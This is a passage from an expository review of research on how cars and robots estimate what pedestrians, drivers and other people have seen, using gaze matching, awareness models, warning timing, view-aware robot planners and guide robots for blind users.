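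A planner that also calculates the pedestrian's view would find that the van is blocking it. When the pedestrian is halfway across the van's lane, the side of the van is 1 metre from them, measured across the road, and the centre of the next lane is 3.5 metres from them in the same direction. They can therefore see 3.5 metres back along the next lane for every metre between the van's front and their path. If the van stops two metres away, they can see 7 metres, which the other car covers in half a second. If it stops ten metres away, they can see 35 metres and have about 2.5 seconds. The van should stop farther back, and warn the pedestrian if the other car does not slow down.

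Head direction would not help here. A pedestrian looking at the van may also be facing the car hidden behind it, and a rule based on head angle would wrongly count them as aware of both. But calculating a pedestrian's view works only if the van has detected the pedestrian. If it is driving past a parked lorry and detects no one, it has to slow down because its sensors might be missing someone.

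## Drivers: estimating which hazards have gone unnoticed

A car can monitor its driver much more closely than it can monitor a pedestrian, because a dashboard camera films the driver's eyes from about a metre away. Manufacturers already use these cameras to detect distraction. Under the European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019, new car models have needed a distraction warning since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026. The technical rules require a warning when the driver keeps looking down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car travels 49 metres in 3.5 seconds.

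The rules do not require the car to detect what the driver has missed. The car gives a distraction warning when the driver looks down, whether or not there is a cyclist, but gives none when the driver faces the road and fails to notice one. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes current systems as effective at spotting overt signs of inattention, such as phone use, and treats a deeper understanding of the driver's awareness as the next challenge. To warn about a particular hazard, the car has to match where the driver is looking with the objects outside.

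### Matching gaze to objects

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, list 11 systems that attempt this. Most follow the same five steps:

1. Estimate the direction of the driver's gaze from a camera facing the driver.
2. Convert that direction into the car's coordinates, so that it points to a place in the road scene.
3. Detect the objects in the scene with a camera facing the road.
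4. Match the gaze to the objects to decide which ones the driver has noticed.
5. Warn the driver about the others when appropriate.

Sharma and Chakraborty (2023), in *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding*, describe a simple speed-limit system from 2005 that gave a high-priority warning only if the driver had not looked at the sign and the car was not complying with it.

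Small errors in estimating a driver's gaze matter because distant hazards take up little of the driver's view. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away takes up about 0.6 degrees. At that distance, an error of 5 degrees puts the estimate more than 4 metres to one side. The car might then warn about a pedestrian the driver is watching or, worse, fail to warn about an unnoticed one because it mistook a look at a nearby van for a look at the pedestrian. Trackers worn like glasses are more accurate than dashboard cameras, but few people would wear them on every journey. Most dashboard systems report only a zone, such as the windscreen or a mirror, which is enough to detect distraction but not to tell whether the driver is looking at a pedestrian or a signpost.

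Errors also accumulate across the steps. If each of the first four steps were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time. Some systems allow for inaccurate gaze estimates by replacing the line of sight with a cone and counting everything inside it as noticed. This prevents some needless warnings, but the system then treats some hazards as noticed when the driver hasn't noticed them. If the road camera misses a cyclist, the system cannot warn the driver, however well it tracks the driver's eyes.

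### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

Perfect matching would still show only where the driver looked, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about a conversation. Drivers sometimes look towards a motorcycle and then pull out in front of it, which researchers call a "looked but failed to see" error. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute such errors partly to shallow processing when attention is elsewhere, and partly to motorcycles being small and blending into a cluttered background.

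Drivers also notice things they have not looked at directly. Sharp central vision covers only about 5 degrees, but peripheral vision is good at detecting movement. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, but they react more slowly to a car braking ahead when they rely on peripheral vision to see it, so noticing something this way is not always enough for safe driving.

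In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested a simple rule that counts an object as noticed if the driver's gaze has fallen on it in the past ten seconds. Twenty people drove in virtual reality and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a new vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. The rule was right 46.9% of the time, which made it less accurate than always answering "not noticed", which would have been right 53.0% of the time.

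Part of this failure comes from the scoring, which counted an object as noticed from the moment the driver pressed the button. The rule was therefore wrong about any object the driver had noticed more than ten seconds earlier and not looked at since. But a warning system would face the same problem, because a real driver also remembers a car seen 15 seconds ago. Having to report every object probably also made these drivers more watchful than usual.

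### Adding peripheral vision and memory

In *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on gaze matching by modelling more of how people see and remember. Their data came from 44 people who wore eye trackers and watched driving videos while moving a steering wheel and pedals to match. At eight junctions, the video paused, the vehicles and pedestrians vanished from the picture, and participants had to say where those vehicles and pedestrians had been. With 28 target objects, this gave 1,232 records of whether a participant was aware of an object.

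The model uses data from the ten seconds before each pause. To account for peripheral vision, it measures how long and how recently an object was within 2.5, 4.1, 9.1 and 15 degrees of the person's gaze. It also uses properties of the object, such as its contrast with the background, its movement and whether its path crosses the car's. To account for short-term memory, it ranks all the objects in the scene by how likely the person is to be aware of them, then raises the scores of roughly the top seven and lowers the rest.

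| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always "not aware") | 55.8% |
| Whether gaze rested on the object, by a fixed rule | 54.9% |
| Whether gaze rested on the object, by a trained classifier | 64.4% |
| Gaze distance and object position | 62.0% |
| The same, plus peripheral vision | 62.3% |
| Gaze distance, object position and object properties | 69.9% |
| The same, plus peripheral vision | 71.5% |
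| The same, plus peripheral vision and memory | 72.4% |

The full model is 8 percentage points better than the best method based on gaze alone, but most of the improvement comes from including the object's properties. Peripheral vision adds at most 1.6 points, and memory adds at most 0.9, which is about 11 of the 1,232 answers. Knowing that an object is hard to spot seems to help more than modeling the driver's eyes in detail.

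Even these gains may be overstated, because Zhu and colleagues chose one of the model's settings by its accuracy on the test data and used some object properties that people had labelled by hand. The pauses also measure memory, so someone who noticed a parked car, rightly dismissed it and then forgot it might count as unaware.

Biswas and colleagues rebuilt part of this model, leaving out memory and most of the object properties, and it scored 65.5% on their data. Their own neural network scored 72.3% on drivers it had not seen in training. It takes a map of the driver's recent gaze and the simulator's outlines of all the objects. When the network was given ordinary colour images instead, its accuracy fell to 54.3%, which shows that the method depends heavily on reliable object detection. *MAAD* (2021) addresses a different weakness, noisy gaze data, by estimating the driver's awareness and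 correcting the gaze signal at the same time.

A system with 72% accuracy would still give many needless warnings. The network found 77% of the objects that drivers had not noticed, but it also wrongly flagged about 32% of those they had noticed, a figure calculated from the published results. Suppose a driver meets 100 hazards and fails to notice five. At the same error rates, the system would give about 34 warnings, only four of them useful, and would miss one of the five unnoticed hazards. Warning about every hazard would give 100 warnings and miss none.

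Many objects in such a scene are not hazards. Biswas (2024), in *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, therefore combined the awareness estimate with an estimate of each object's importance, based on how changes in the object's behaviour would affect the car's planned path. He demonstrated this on recordings of simulated drives, so no driver received the alerts.

### Does fitting the warning to the driver help?

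Experiments on warnings have mostly adapted them to whether the driver is distracted, rather than to which hazard the driver has missed. Smith, Bakowski and Witt (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology*, tested drivers in a simulator when the car in front suddenly braked. Some were doing a task that took their eyes off the road. The warning was a red flash that drew their eyes towards the road, either alone or with a tone. The table shows how many drivers in each group crashed.

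| | Flash and tone | Flash only | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted drivers | 3 of 17 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Attentive drivers | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 19 |

The warnings clearly helped distracted drivers, who also released the accelerator sooner, but made no significant difference to attentive ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that a car could omit the tone, or the whole warning, for attentive drivers with little loss of safety. That is plausible, but groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The attentive drivers also had no other task, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who face the road while thinking about something else.

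*Gaze position modulates the effectiveness of forward collision warnings for drowsy drivers* reports a similar pattern in another simulator. Warnings made drowsy drivers respond faster only if they were looking away from the road when the danger arose.

A car can also use its estimate of distraction to warn earlier. In a further test by Smith and colleagues, distracted drivers who got an alert 0.5 seconds after the car ahead braked began braking at 2.26 seconds on average, compared with 3.11 seconds for those who got it at 1.5 seconds. Drivers warned one second earlier therefore braked 0.85 seconds sooner, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about 24 metres.

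The main argument for withholding warnings is that drivers tire of them and may ignore them or switch them off. *Adapting Collision Warnings to Estimates of Driver Distraction* points out that, even in the same traffic, drivers may welcome or resent an alert depending on their state of mind. A system called AttenD gives the driver a two-second allowance that runs down while they look away from the road, and warns them when it reaches zero. In a field study described by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, drivers found one warning every 10 kilometres excessive, and the researchers had to suppress warnings in urban areas at speeds below 50 km/h.

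There is little direct evidence that matching warnings to missed hazards solves this problem. Of the 11 systems that Kotseruba and Tsotsos list, researchers had tested only one in a field study, with four drivers on routes around a university campus. That system had better rates of valid and false alarms than a standard collision warning, but on some routes it failed to warn in about 9% of cases. The simulator experiments cannot show whether drivers learn to ignore a system over months. In an earlier experiment, drivers reacted 1.32 seconds faster the second time a car braked in front of them, so Smith and colleagues compared separate groups instead of testing the same people repeatedly.

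Under the rule for warning the walker about the box, a 72% accurate estimate of a driver's awareness is a poor reason to withhold a warning when a crash could kill someone. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether to mention a minor hazard or how early to warn about a serious one.

### When a spoken warning comes too late

A beep alerts the driver without identifying the hazard. Speech can identify it but takes time. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 0.3 seconds per word, so an 11-word message about a car joining from the right takes 3.3 seconds. "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds, but a driver who doesn't know the reason might brake too hard and be hit from behind.

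Hsu and colleagues trained a program to choose when to speak, what to say and how long the message should be. It accounts for the time until the listener has heard enough to act, the delay before they react, and how long they keep following the advice. Hsu's team tested it in three simulated tasks, including driving on a motorway where cars join from the side without noticing the driver. The simulated driver falsely believes these cars will give way.

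In the driving task, a version that assumed people hear and react instantly succeeded 28% of the time. Allowing for the length of the message raised this to 87%, and also allowing for reaction time raised it to 93%. Most of the improvement came from allowing for message length, since the last gain is small compared with the variation between runs. In a spacecraft-landing task, the program learned to give short alerts first and save longer explanations for when the craft was stable. A message can also give the instruction before the reason, so that the listener can start acting before the message ends.

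The results depend on listeners reacting very quickly. The program assumed a reaction delay of two time steps, or about 0.6 seconds. When Hsu and colleagues raised the delay to three steps in the spacecraft task, success fell from 97% to 11%, even for a program trained on that delay. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, distracted drivers who got the early alert began braking about 1.8 seconds after it. Hsu and colleagues had no human participants and used a language model to estimate how quickly people would understand each message. They also decided in advance what the simulated driver did not know, so the results cover how to deliver a warning but not how to discover that someone needs one.

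### Steering the driver's eyes

A car could try to make the driver look at a hazard instead of describing it. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes this for partly automated cars that meet something they cannot identify and ask the driver to take over. The car would track the driver's gaze and project a series of cues onto the windscreen that lead from where the driver is looking, past other relevant objects, to the hazard. Sounds would become more urgent as the danger grew.

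This concept has no prototype or user study, and earlier results give some reasons for doubt. Smith and colleagues tried adding a warning icon on the centre console, where distracted drivers were looking. Drivers released the accelerator after 1.51 seconds on average, compared with 1.36 seconds when they saw only the flash towards the road. The difference was not significant, but the icon showed no benefit. A trail of cues might also use up time the driver needs for braking. Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that conspicuous markers can hide a pedestrian's posture or distract from other objects, and suggest subtler cues such as a virtual shadow. Even if the driver looks at the hazard, the car still has to determine whether the driver has understood it.

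### What an attentive driver cannot perceive

A driver may look straight at the car ahead and be unable to see that it has begun to brake. Gaze matching would correctly count the driver as aware of the car, but the driver does not yet know that it is braking. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) includes this perceptual limit in a model developed at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, the driverless-car company.

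Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects and prefers. For a driver, these include making progress, staying in lane and not crashing. The model maintains a set of hypotheses about what the other vehicle is doing and simulates how each might develop. It accumulates "surprise" as events make its current plan look worse, and searches for a new plan when the total reaches a threshold.

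The simulated driver does not observe distances and speeds directly. It observes the angle φ that the other vehicle takes up in its view, and the rate at which that angle grows, known as looming. For a vehicle of width *w* at distance *d*, φ is roughly *w*/*d*, so the same error in the angle produces four times the error in distance when the vehicle is twice as far away. The driver also cannot detect looming below a certain rate, *r*. Looming follows the earlier formula for an approaching car, *wv*/*d*², with *v* now the closing speed, so the driver can detect that the gap is closing only if

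*v* > *rd*²/*w*

With an illustrative detection threshold of 0.003 radians per second for the growth of a car's visual angle, a driver would notice that a car 1.8 metres wide was getting closer only if the closing speed exceeded about 5 km/h at 30 metres, or about 22 km/h at 60 metres. In one simulation, the driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

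Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, a car turning into the driver's lane at a junction without giving way. The model reproduced the main patterns in people's reactions and collisions in all three. Removing the looming threshold made the model brake too soon when the car ahead was far away, but made little difference in the other two emergencies, where the relevant movement was mostly sideways.

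In those two cases, what drivers expected mattered more than what they could see. Without the assumption that other drivers usually follow the rules, the model avoided nearly all the junction collisions. People often crashed when the turning car approached without stopping, probably in part because they expected it to give way. Telling such a driver that there is a car on the right would add nothing, but a warning that it isn't stopping might help.

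Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out many perceptual limits. Its account of looming applies only to objects straight ahead, so it has no threshold for detecting sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also omits the driver's field of view, the difference between central and peripheral vision, the effects of fog, rain, darkness and glare, and how easy an object is to spot. An earlier version covered occlusion and drivers who divide their attention between the road and another task, but they say that situations with several hidden road users need more work.

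The model also treats other road users as if they never respond to the driver. It does not represent distracted drivers either, although they are the ones most likely to need a warning. In the most difficult junction test, about 10% of the people crashed without any noticeable reaction, which Schumann and colleagues suggest may be due to distraction.

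## Laboratory studies of robots that track what a person has seen

In a laboratory, researchers can control what a person sees by masking part of a screen or handing out glasses that hide the floor. They then know what the person cannot have seen, which they can only estimate from road recordings and driver studies. They can also let a robot act on its estimate of what the person has seen, with little danger to anyone. The drawbacks are small groups of people, simple tasks and artificial limits on sight.

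### Two wrenches and a blind corner

If an astronaut asks a robot for "the wrench" when the robot can see two wrenches and the astronaut can see only one, the robot faces the same problem as in the Director Task. Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues built a robot that solved several such problems, described in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (2005). They had studied recordings of astronauts training for an assembly task. Schultz (2007), in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that the astronauts had to take someone else's perspective, or get someone to take theirs, about 25% of the time. *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005) reports that when a request was ambiguous to the robot, people preferred it to ask for clarification or take their perspective.

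Other researchers applied the idea to movement. Sisbot, Marin-Urias and colleagues (2007), in *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner*, considered people's field of vision when choosing a robot's path, so that the robot would avoid suddenly appearing from somewhere a person could not see. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a later planner for hospitals that still considers field of vision, but only within 1.5 metres of the person. Farther away, it treats passing behind someone as no worse than passing in front.

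Sometimes a robot and a person cannot see each other. *Watch out! There may be a Human* (Singamaneni, Favier and Alami, 2022) describes a planner that finds corners up to 5 metres ahead and places an imaginary person behind each one, walking towards the robot. The robot then keeps away from the corner and slows down. At doorways, this avoidance was so strong that the robot could not go through. The planner therefore ignores the imaginary people in narrow passages and limits the robot's speed there to 0.3 metres per second.

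The calculation assumes that a real person would react within half a second and then slow down, but someone who is distracted or has dementia may not.

### A robotic attendant for people with dementia

People in the early stages of dementia often walk well but pay less attention to their surroundings. Koide and Miura (2020), in *Collision Risk Assessment via Awareness Estimation Toward Robotic Attendant*, describe a distracted elderly man who was heading for a traffic cone when a caregiver alerted him. He stumbled slightly but was not hurt. Koide and Miura want a robot to similarly follow a person and warn them only about obstacles they have not noticed.

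A robot following someone cannot see their face, so it has to use their path to judge what they have noticed, like the observer of the walker and the box. Koide and Miura trained a neural network to do this. It takes a series of overhead maps centred on the person and produces two maps, one showing obstacles the person is likely to hit and the other showing where they will probably go.

Training the network required many examples of people walking into things. Collecting these would be dangerous, and people cannot make themselves unaware of an object. Koide and Miura instead assumed that a person who is unaware of an object walks as if it were not there. They took recordings of people walking in streets and a shopping centre and drew virtual obstacles on their paths, so that a person who had crossed an empty floor appeared to be walking into something. They trained the network on 2,000 sequences.

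In a test on 100 more sequences with virtual obstacles, the network detected 30% of the collisions from 10 metres away and over 80% from 4 metres. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, 4 metres leaves about four seconds for a warning.

Four university students then walked towards a light cardboard box while wearing glasses that hid it. The researchers moved the box after every walk. The students hit it in 10 of 15 walks, and the network predicted all 10 collisions from 10 metres away. It also wrongly predicted a collision in two of the other five walks, but corrected one of these predictions by the time the student was 1 metre from the box.

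This is encouraging but weak evidence. The network detected ten collisions out of ten, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. It gave two false alarms in five walks, so the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest because the same four people did all the walks. A program that always predicted a collision would also have caught all ten, so the evidence that the network can tell the cases apart comes only from the other five walks.

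The trial also did not test whether the network could detect if a student had noticed the box. None of the students could see it, so those who avoided it presumably did so by luck. The network only had to predict where they would walk, and extending their path in a straight line might have worked as well. A better trial would include walks with clear glasses, in which some students saw the box and planned to turn at the last moment.

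The robot made predictions but never intervened. Koide and Miura note that telling a person with dementia about an obstacle may not be enough, and that the robot may have to step in physically. Physical intervention makes false alarms more serious, because grabbing someone needlessly could cause a fall, whereas an unnecessary warning is only a nuisance.

### Learning where people look

To predict what a moving person will miss, a robot must also predict where the person will look next. Bhatt and colleagues recorded eight volunteers playing a game in which they moved a simulated robot with the keyboard and turned its cone of vision with the mouse. The players could always see the goal, but they could see obstacles, some moving and some still, only inside the cone.

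The researchers trained a model on these recordings to imitate both the steering and the looking. They compared it with a version whose cone turned at a constant rate, and measured how much of the time each was dangerously close to an obstacle.

| | Time close to an obstacle |
|---|---|
| Human players | 1.46% |
| Model that learned where to look | 4.64% |
| Model with a constantly turning view | 9.06% |

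Learning where to look roughly halved the time the model spent close to obstacles, but that was still about three times as long as people spent. Both versions of the model had a restricted view, so the comparison shows the benefit of looking in the right places. It does not measure how much worse a model would do if it assumed that the players could see everything, which matters more for predicting people.

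Bhatt and colleagues also ran the model on a small car, which turned its view from side to side and avoided stationary obstacles. The demonstration shows that the model is fast enough to control a real vehicle. But the car imitated people and did not have to predict or protect anyone.

### Making sure the person sees

If a robot knows what a person can see, it can sometimes fill a gap in the person's knowledge without speaking. In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025) built a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot prepare steak together. While the person chops onions, the robot may wash a plate or move an ingredient behind them. The person then acts on outdated beliefs about the kitchen, for instance by going to fetch a plate that the robot has already taken.

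The planner keeps a separate record of what the person believes about the kitchen. It assumes the person has a 120-degree view and needs to see something for three time steps to register it. If showing the person something would save enough work later, the robot takes extra time to do so. In one case, it walked beside the person for three steps so they would notice the onion it was carrying. In another, it waited for the person to turn round before taking a plate.

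Hsu and colleagues tested this planner with 27 people in two kitchen layouts. In one layout, people had a more accurate picture of the kitchen and interrupted their tasks less often with this planner than with one that assumed they saw everything. In the other, which had an island in the middle, neither measure differed significantly, probably because people could see most of the room. Some participants found the robot's detours confusing.

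### The vision-aware filter

The filter by Fu and colleagues extends this approach. It uses the Bayesian update described earlier to estimate the width of the person's view instead of assuming it, and it can steer a robot out of view as well as into it. It also works with any existing robot control program, as long as it has a model of how the person behaves.

For each action the robot might take, the filter simulates the next few moments and calculates a visibility cost, the expected fraction of that time the robot would spend in the person's view:

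*C*(*a*, θ) = (1/*H*) × Σ P(robot is in view at step *k*)

Here *H* is the number of simulated steps, θ is the angle of the person's view, and the sum runs over the steps from 1 to *H*. The filter averages this cost over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. It then chooses the action with the lowest value of

−log π(*a*) + λ × average *C*(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the probability the original program gives to the action. A positive λ keeps the robot out of view, a negative λ brings it into view, and a λ of zero leaves the program's preferences unchanged.

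Suppose a robot's program gives a probability of 0.6 to a short route and 0.3 to a longer one that passes in front of the person. On average, the robot would be in view 12.5% of the time on the short route and 62.5% on the longer one. The robot takes the route with the lower score. With λ at −1, the short route scores 0.39 and the longer one 0.58, so it takes the short route. With λ at −2, the scores are 0.26 and −0.05, so it takes the longer one.

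The filter evaluates only actions that the original program allows, and it relies on that program to rule out unsafe ones because the visibility cost does not measure danger. It rejects actions that would delay the robot too much, and it does not intervene while its estimate of the width of the person's view is still uncertain.

### Cooking in view

Fu and colleagues first tested the filter with simulated people in the cooking game Overcooked, where a person and a robot in separate parts of a kitchen must pass each other ingredients. Steering the robot into view increased the number of dishes delivered with all three programs they tried. The table shows the average number delivered, out of a maximum of three, with the program they later used in their study of real people.

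| Person's view | No filter | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 90° | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 360° | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.50 |

At 30°, it clearly helped for the person to see the robot. At the wider angles, steering the robot out of view helped almost as much as steering it into view, so most of the gain there cannot come from visibility. This program wrongly assumes that the person sees everything, and changing its choices in either direction may have stopped it from repeating bad ones. Adding a filter that changed the robot's actions at random would help test this.

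Twelve people then played both the cooking game and a driving game, playing each game with three versions of the robots. A mask on the screen limited six of the players to a 30-degree view and the other six to a 60-degree view.

| | No filter | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: subtasks completed per person | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
| Cooking: dishes delivered by all 12 people | 0 | 1 | 6 |
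| Driving: collisions per session | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Driving: distance per session | 1,779 m | 1,855 m | 1,733 m |

In the cooking game, participants completed more than three times as many subtasks with the in-view robot as with the unfiltered one, and 10 of the 12 liked the in-view robot best. One wrote that it seemed to be showing them the food on purpose.

The design of the game probably exaggerated this benefit. Players chose subtasks from a menu, and their chef carried them out automatically. They could choose to look for an item only after they had seen the robot carrying it, so a robot that stayed in view gave them more subtasks to choose from. In a real kitchen, a person could turn around, search the counter or ask where the onion was. The result is good evidence that a robot helps people by staying in view when they have no other way to find out what it has done.

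### Driving out of view

In the driving game, the participant drove through traffic for 60 seconds while the filter adjusted the speed of nearby cars. Multiplying the averages by 12 gives 15 collisions without the filter, 14 with cars steering out of view and 17 with cars steering into view. Staying out of view therefore appeared to prevent one collision, and Fu and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

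Simulated drivers benefited more. With one type of traffic, steering cars out of the driver's view reduced average collisions from 4.03 to 2.62 per session. Fu and colleagues suggest that cars ahead sped up to leave the driver's view, which spread out the traffic. Steering cars into view put more of them in the driver's way, and with another type of traffic it increased the driver's lane changes from 19.9 to 27.8 per session.

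This explanation suggests that clearer traffic made driving easier, not that being unseen made the cars safer. A car hidden beside the driver is dangerous because the driver might change lanes into it, while a car that has driven away is not. The visibility cost is the same for both cars, since neither is in view. With a 30-degree view in the second type of traffic, the filter did not help in either direction, and most of the simulated driver's collisions were with vehicles it had never seen.

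To separate the two effects, researchers could make the cars speed up by the same amount regardless of what the driver can see. If collisions fell just as much, the benefit would come from the extra space. They could also keep the traffic the same and widen the driver's view to measure how many collisions happen because the driver cannot see a car.

The participants found the out-of-view cars significantly more helpful than the unfiltered ones, and seven of the 12 preferred them. This preference is not evidence of safety, since people may well like cars that get out of their way.

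### What a fixed field of view leaves out

Fu and colleagues fixed each participant's view at 30 or 60 degrees for the whole session. Real attention narrows when a task becomes difficult and shifts when something moves, and they name tracking these changes as the next step. The mask also pointed wherever the chef or car was facing, so players could not glance to one side. Players could still overlook things that were visible inside the mask, and the filter could not account for this.

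The study also does not show whether estimating the person's view was useful, because it compared the filter with no filter but not with one that always used a 60-degree view. If the fixed version worked just as well, the benefit would come from steering the robot and not from estimating each person's view. Testing whether the filter updates in time would also require the view to change during a session. If a cook's wide view narrowed as they began to concentrate on chopping, for example, a filter still using the wide view might wrongly record that they had seen the robot take a plate.

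### What a dozen people can show

Twelve people were enough to detect the difference in the cooking game. Each person played with every version of the robot, so differences in skill mattered less. The reported significance level (*p* < 0.001) is possible only if all or nearly all of them completed more subtasks with the in-view robot. More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not solve the problem with the menu.

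Small studies are much less useful for measuring rare events and small differences. If collisions happen independently at the rates in the driving game, researchers would need roughly 2,700 one-minute drives with each kind of traffic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need to observe about 300 collisions without a miss to be reasonably confident that the robotic attendant misses fewer than 1%.

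The choice of people and places matters too. Repeated trials with four students cannot show how someone with dementia walks. The kitchen study by Hsu and colleagues had more participants than the other two studies, but its result still depended on the layout. Testing ten layouts might have been more informative than testing another 27 people in the same two layouts.

### Speaking only when a fact is missing

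A robot cannot always move to where the person will see what they need to know, and explaining everything aloud would distract them. Buehler and Weisswange (2020), in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, designed an assistant that extends the rule for warning the walker about the box to any fact a person might lack. The assistant estimates a message's value by predicting what the person will do with and without it.

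In the main example, a simulated person walking through a small maze believes that a closed door is open. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and each message a penalty of 1.5. She turns right twice, and the second turn makes sense only if she thinks she can go through the door, so the assistant tells her that it is closed. Telling her to turn around would also have corrected her route, but she would not have known why.

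The assistant sometimes stays silent even when the person lacks a fact. If she is unsure about the door but will see it after one more step, she doesn't need a message. In another case, she is wrong about where her goal is, but the mistake sends her the right way. If the assistant told her the true location, she would first go to check the door, which is closed, and lose time. The assistant can share only one fact at a time, so it says nothing. Silence saves time in the maze, but it leaves her with a false belief that could cause trouble later if her plans changed. A designer would need to weigh that risk when deciding when the assistant should stay silent.

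Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange (2021), in *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation*, tried the approach with 14 people and a real robot arm. Each person worked with the arm to prepare sushi on a screen, using recipes with similar-looking ingredients. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the person looked. The assistant could show a recipe or highlight a location, for example when someone was about to use the wrong shellfish.

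Participants made significantly fewer errors with the messages and recovered sooner from false beliefs. But the software took about eight seconds to plan each step, while people acted about every two seconds. One of the researchers therefore decided when to send the messages, following the same principles as the software. When the team later ran the software on the recordings, it made a similar decision for 74% of the researcher's messages and would have sent more messages overall. The experiment shows that well-chosen messages help, but it doesn't show that the software can choose them well enough or quickly enough.

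A person may also lack a general rule, not just a fact about the current scene. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. Telling the cook to use a pot prevents one accident, but explaining that pressure can build up inside a sealed shell may also prevent a similar one with a different food.

The SENSEI system compares a person's actions with an expert's to work out which rules the person has wrong or does not know. In a test, 20 people played a version of Overcooked, and each had two instructions withheld, such as how to open a locked door. SENSEI identified 89.5% of the gaps, but only 55.5% of its corrections were needed. Participants reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones per session, yet rated the system 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness.

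The overlap between participants' actions and the expert's rose from 0.736 on the first attempt to 0.844 on the second. Everyone received tips between the two attempts, with no untipped group for comparison, so some of that rise may come from practice. The comparison with an expert can also mislead the system when a person uses a different method that works equally well.

SENSEI looks for rules the person does not know, not for objects they have not seen. A player who takes a longer route because they have not noticed a door may behave exactly like one who does not know how to open it. Explaining how to open it would not help the first player, who needs to know that the door is there.

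## Guide robots and AI describers for blind people

A robot that guides a blind person can assume they haven't seen the kerb, so it doesn't have to work this out from their path or gaze. The harder part is giving them the right information and keeping them from harm. But users differ in what they can perceive. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz et al., 2026) cites estimates that about 43 million people are blind and more than 295 million have moderate to severe visual impairment, so most people who might use such aids have some sight. Blind people also learn a great deal from sound and touch.

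### What a guide dog does

A guide dog's handler knows the route and tells the dog to go forward, left or right, and the dog finds a safe path in that direction. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, explains how they cross a street. At the kerb, the handler listens and says "forward" when the traffic is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn across their path or run a red light, and disobeys the command until it is safe to go. Dogs also refuse to step off a subway platform when no train is there. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What is intelligent disobedience* (2025) adds the example of a dog refusing a command to board a bus when there is a large gap in front of it.

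The refusal is temporary, unlike in Hornig and Mirsky's game, where a dangerous crossing stays dangerous. But as in the game, the dog can react to the danger without working out what the handler has perceived.

Guide dogs do not tell their handlers about every obstacle they avoid. For *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot*, Hwang, Xia and colleagues (2022) interviewed five handlers and three trainers. One trainer said that a person could have a guide dog for ten years without learning of an obstacle that the dog always goes around, whereas a cane user finds every obstacle. Being guided around obstacles makes walking faster and smoother, but leaves the handler knowing less about the street.

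At a kerb, the dog instead draws attention to the danger. Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) spoke to 26 handlers and nine trainers for *GuideNav* and concluded that a robot should likewise stop within one stride of the kerb, so that the person can find the edge with a foot and decide when to cross.

### Planning for two bodies

Most guide robots carry their sensors 30 to 50 centimetres above the ground. A robot that low can walk under a branch level with the user's face, and its planner will treat the route as clear. In GuideNav, trainers said that a safe path needs at least 0.9 metres of clearance to the side and 1.8 metres of height.

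In *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) strapped a phone with a depth sensor to the user's chest. The phone could override the robot's steering whenever something came too close to the user. Six blindfolded sighted people walked down a hallway containing five obstacles. Two cabinets and a chair blocked both the robot and the person, while a hanging lamp and a bent branch were obstacles only the person could hit.

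| | No help | Robot | Robot and phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per person | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Time to finish | 41.5 s | 36.2 s | 52.2 s |

The robot avoided the furniture well, but people still collided with obstacles because it did not account for where their bodies were. Adding the phone prevented only four more collisions among the six people, so how much it helped is very uncertain. When people bent down to follow the robot more closely, the phone pointed at the floor and missed the hanging obstacles.

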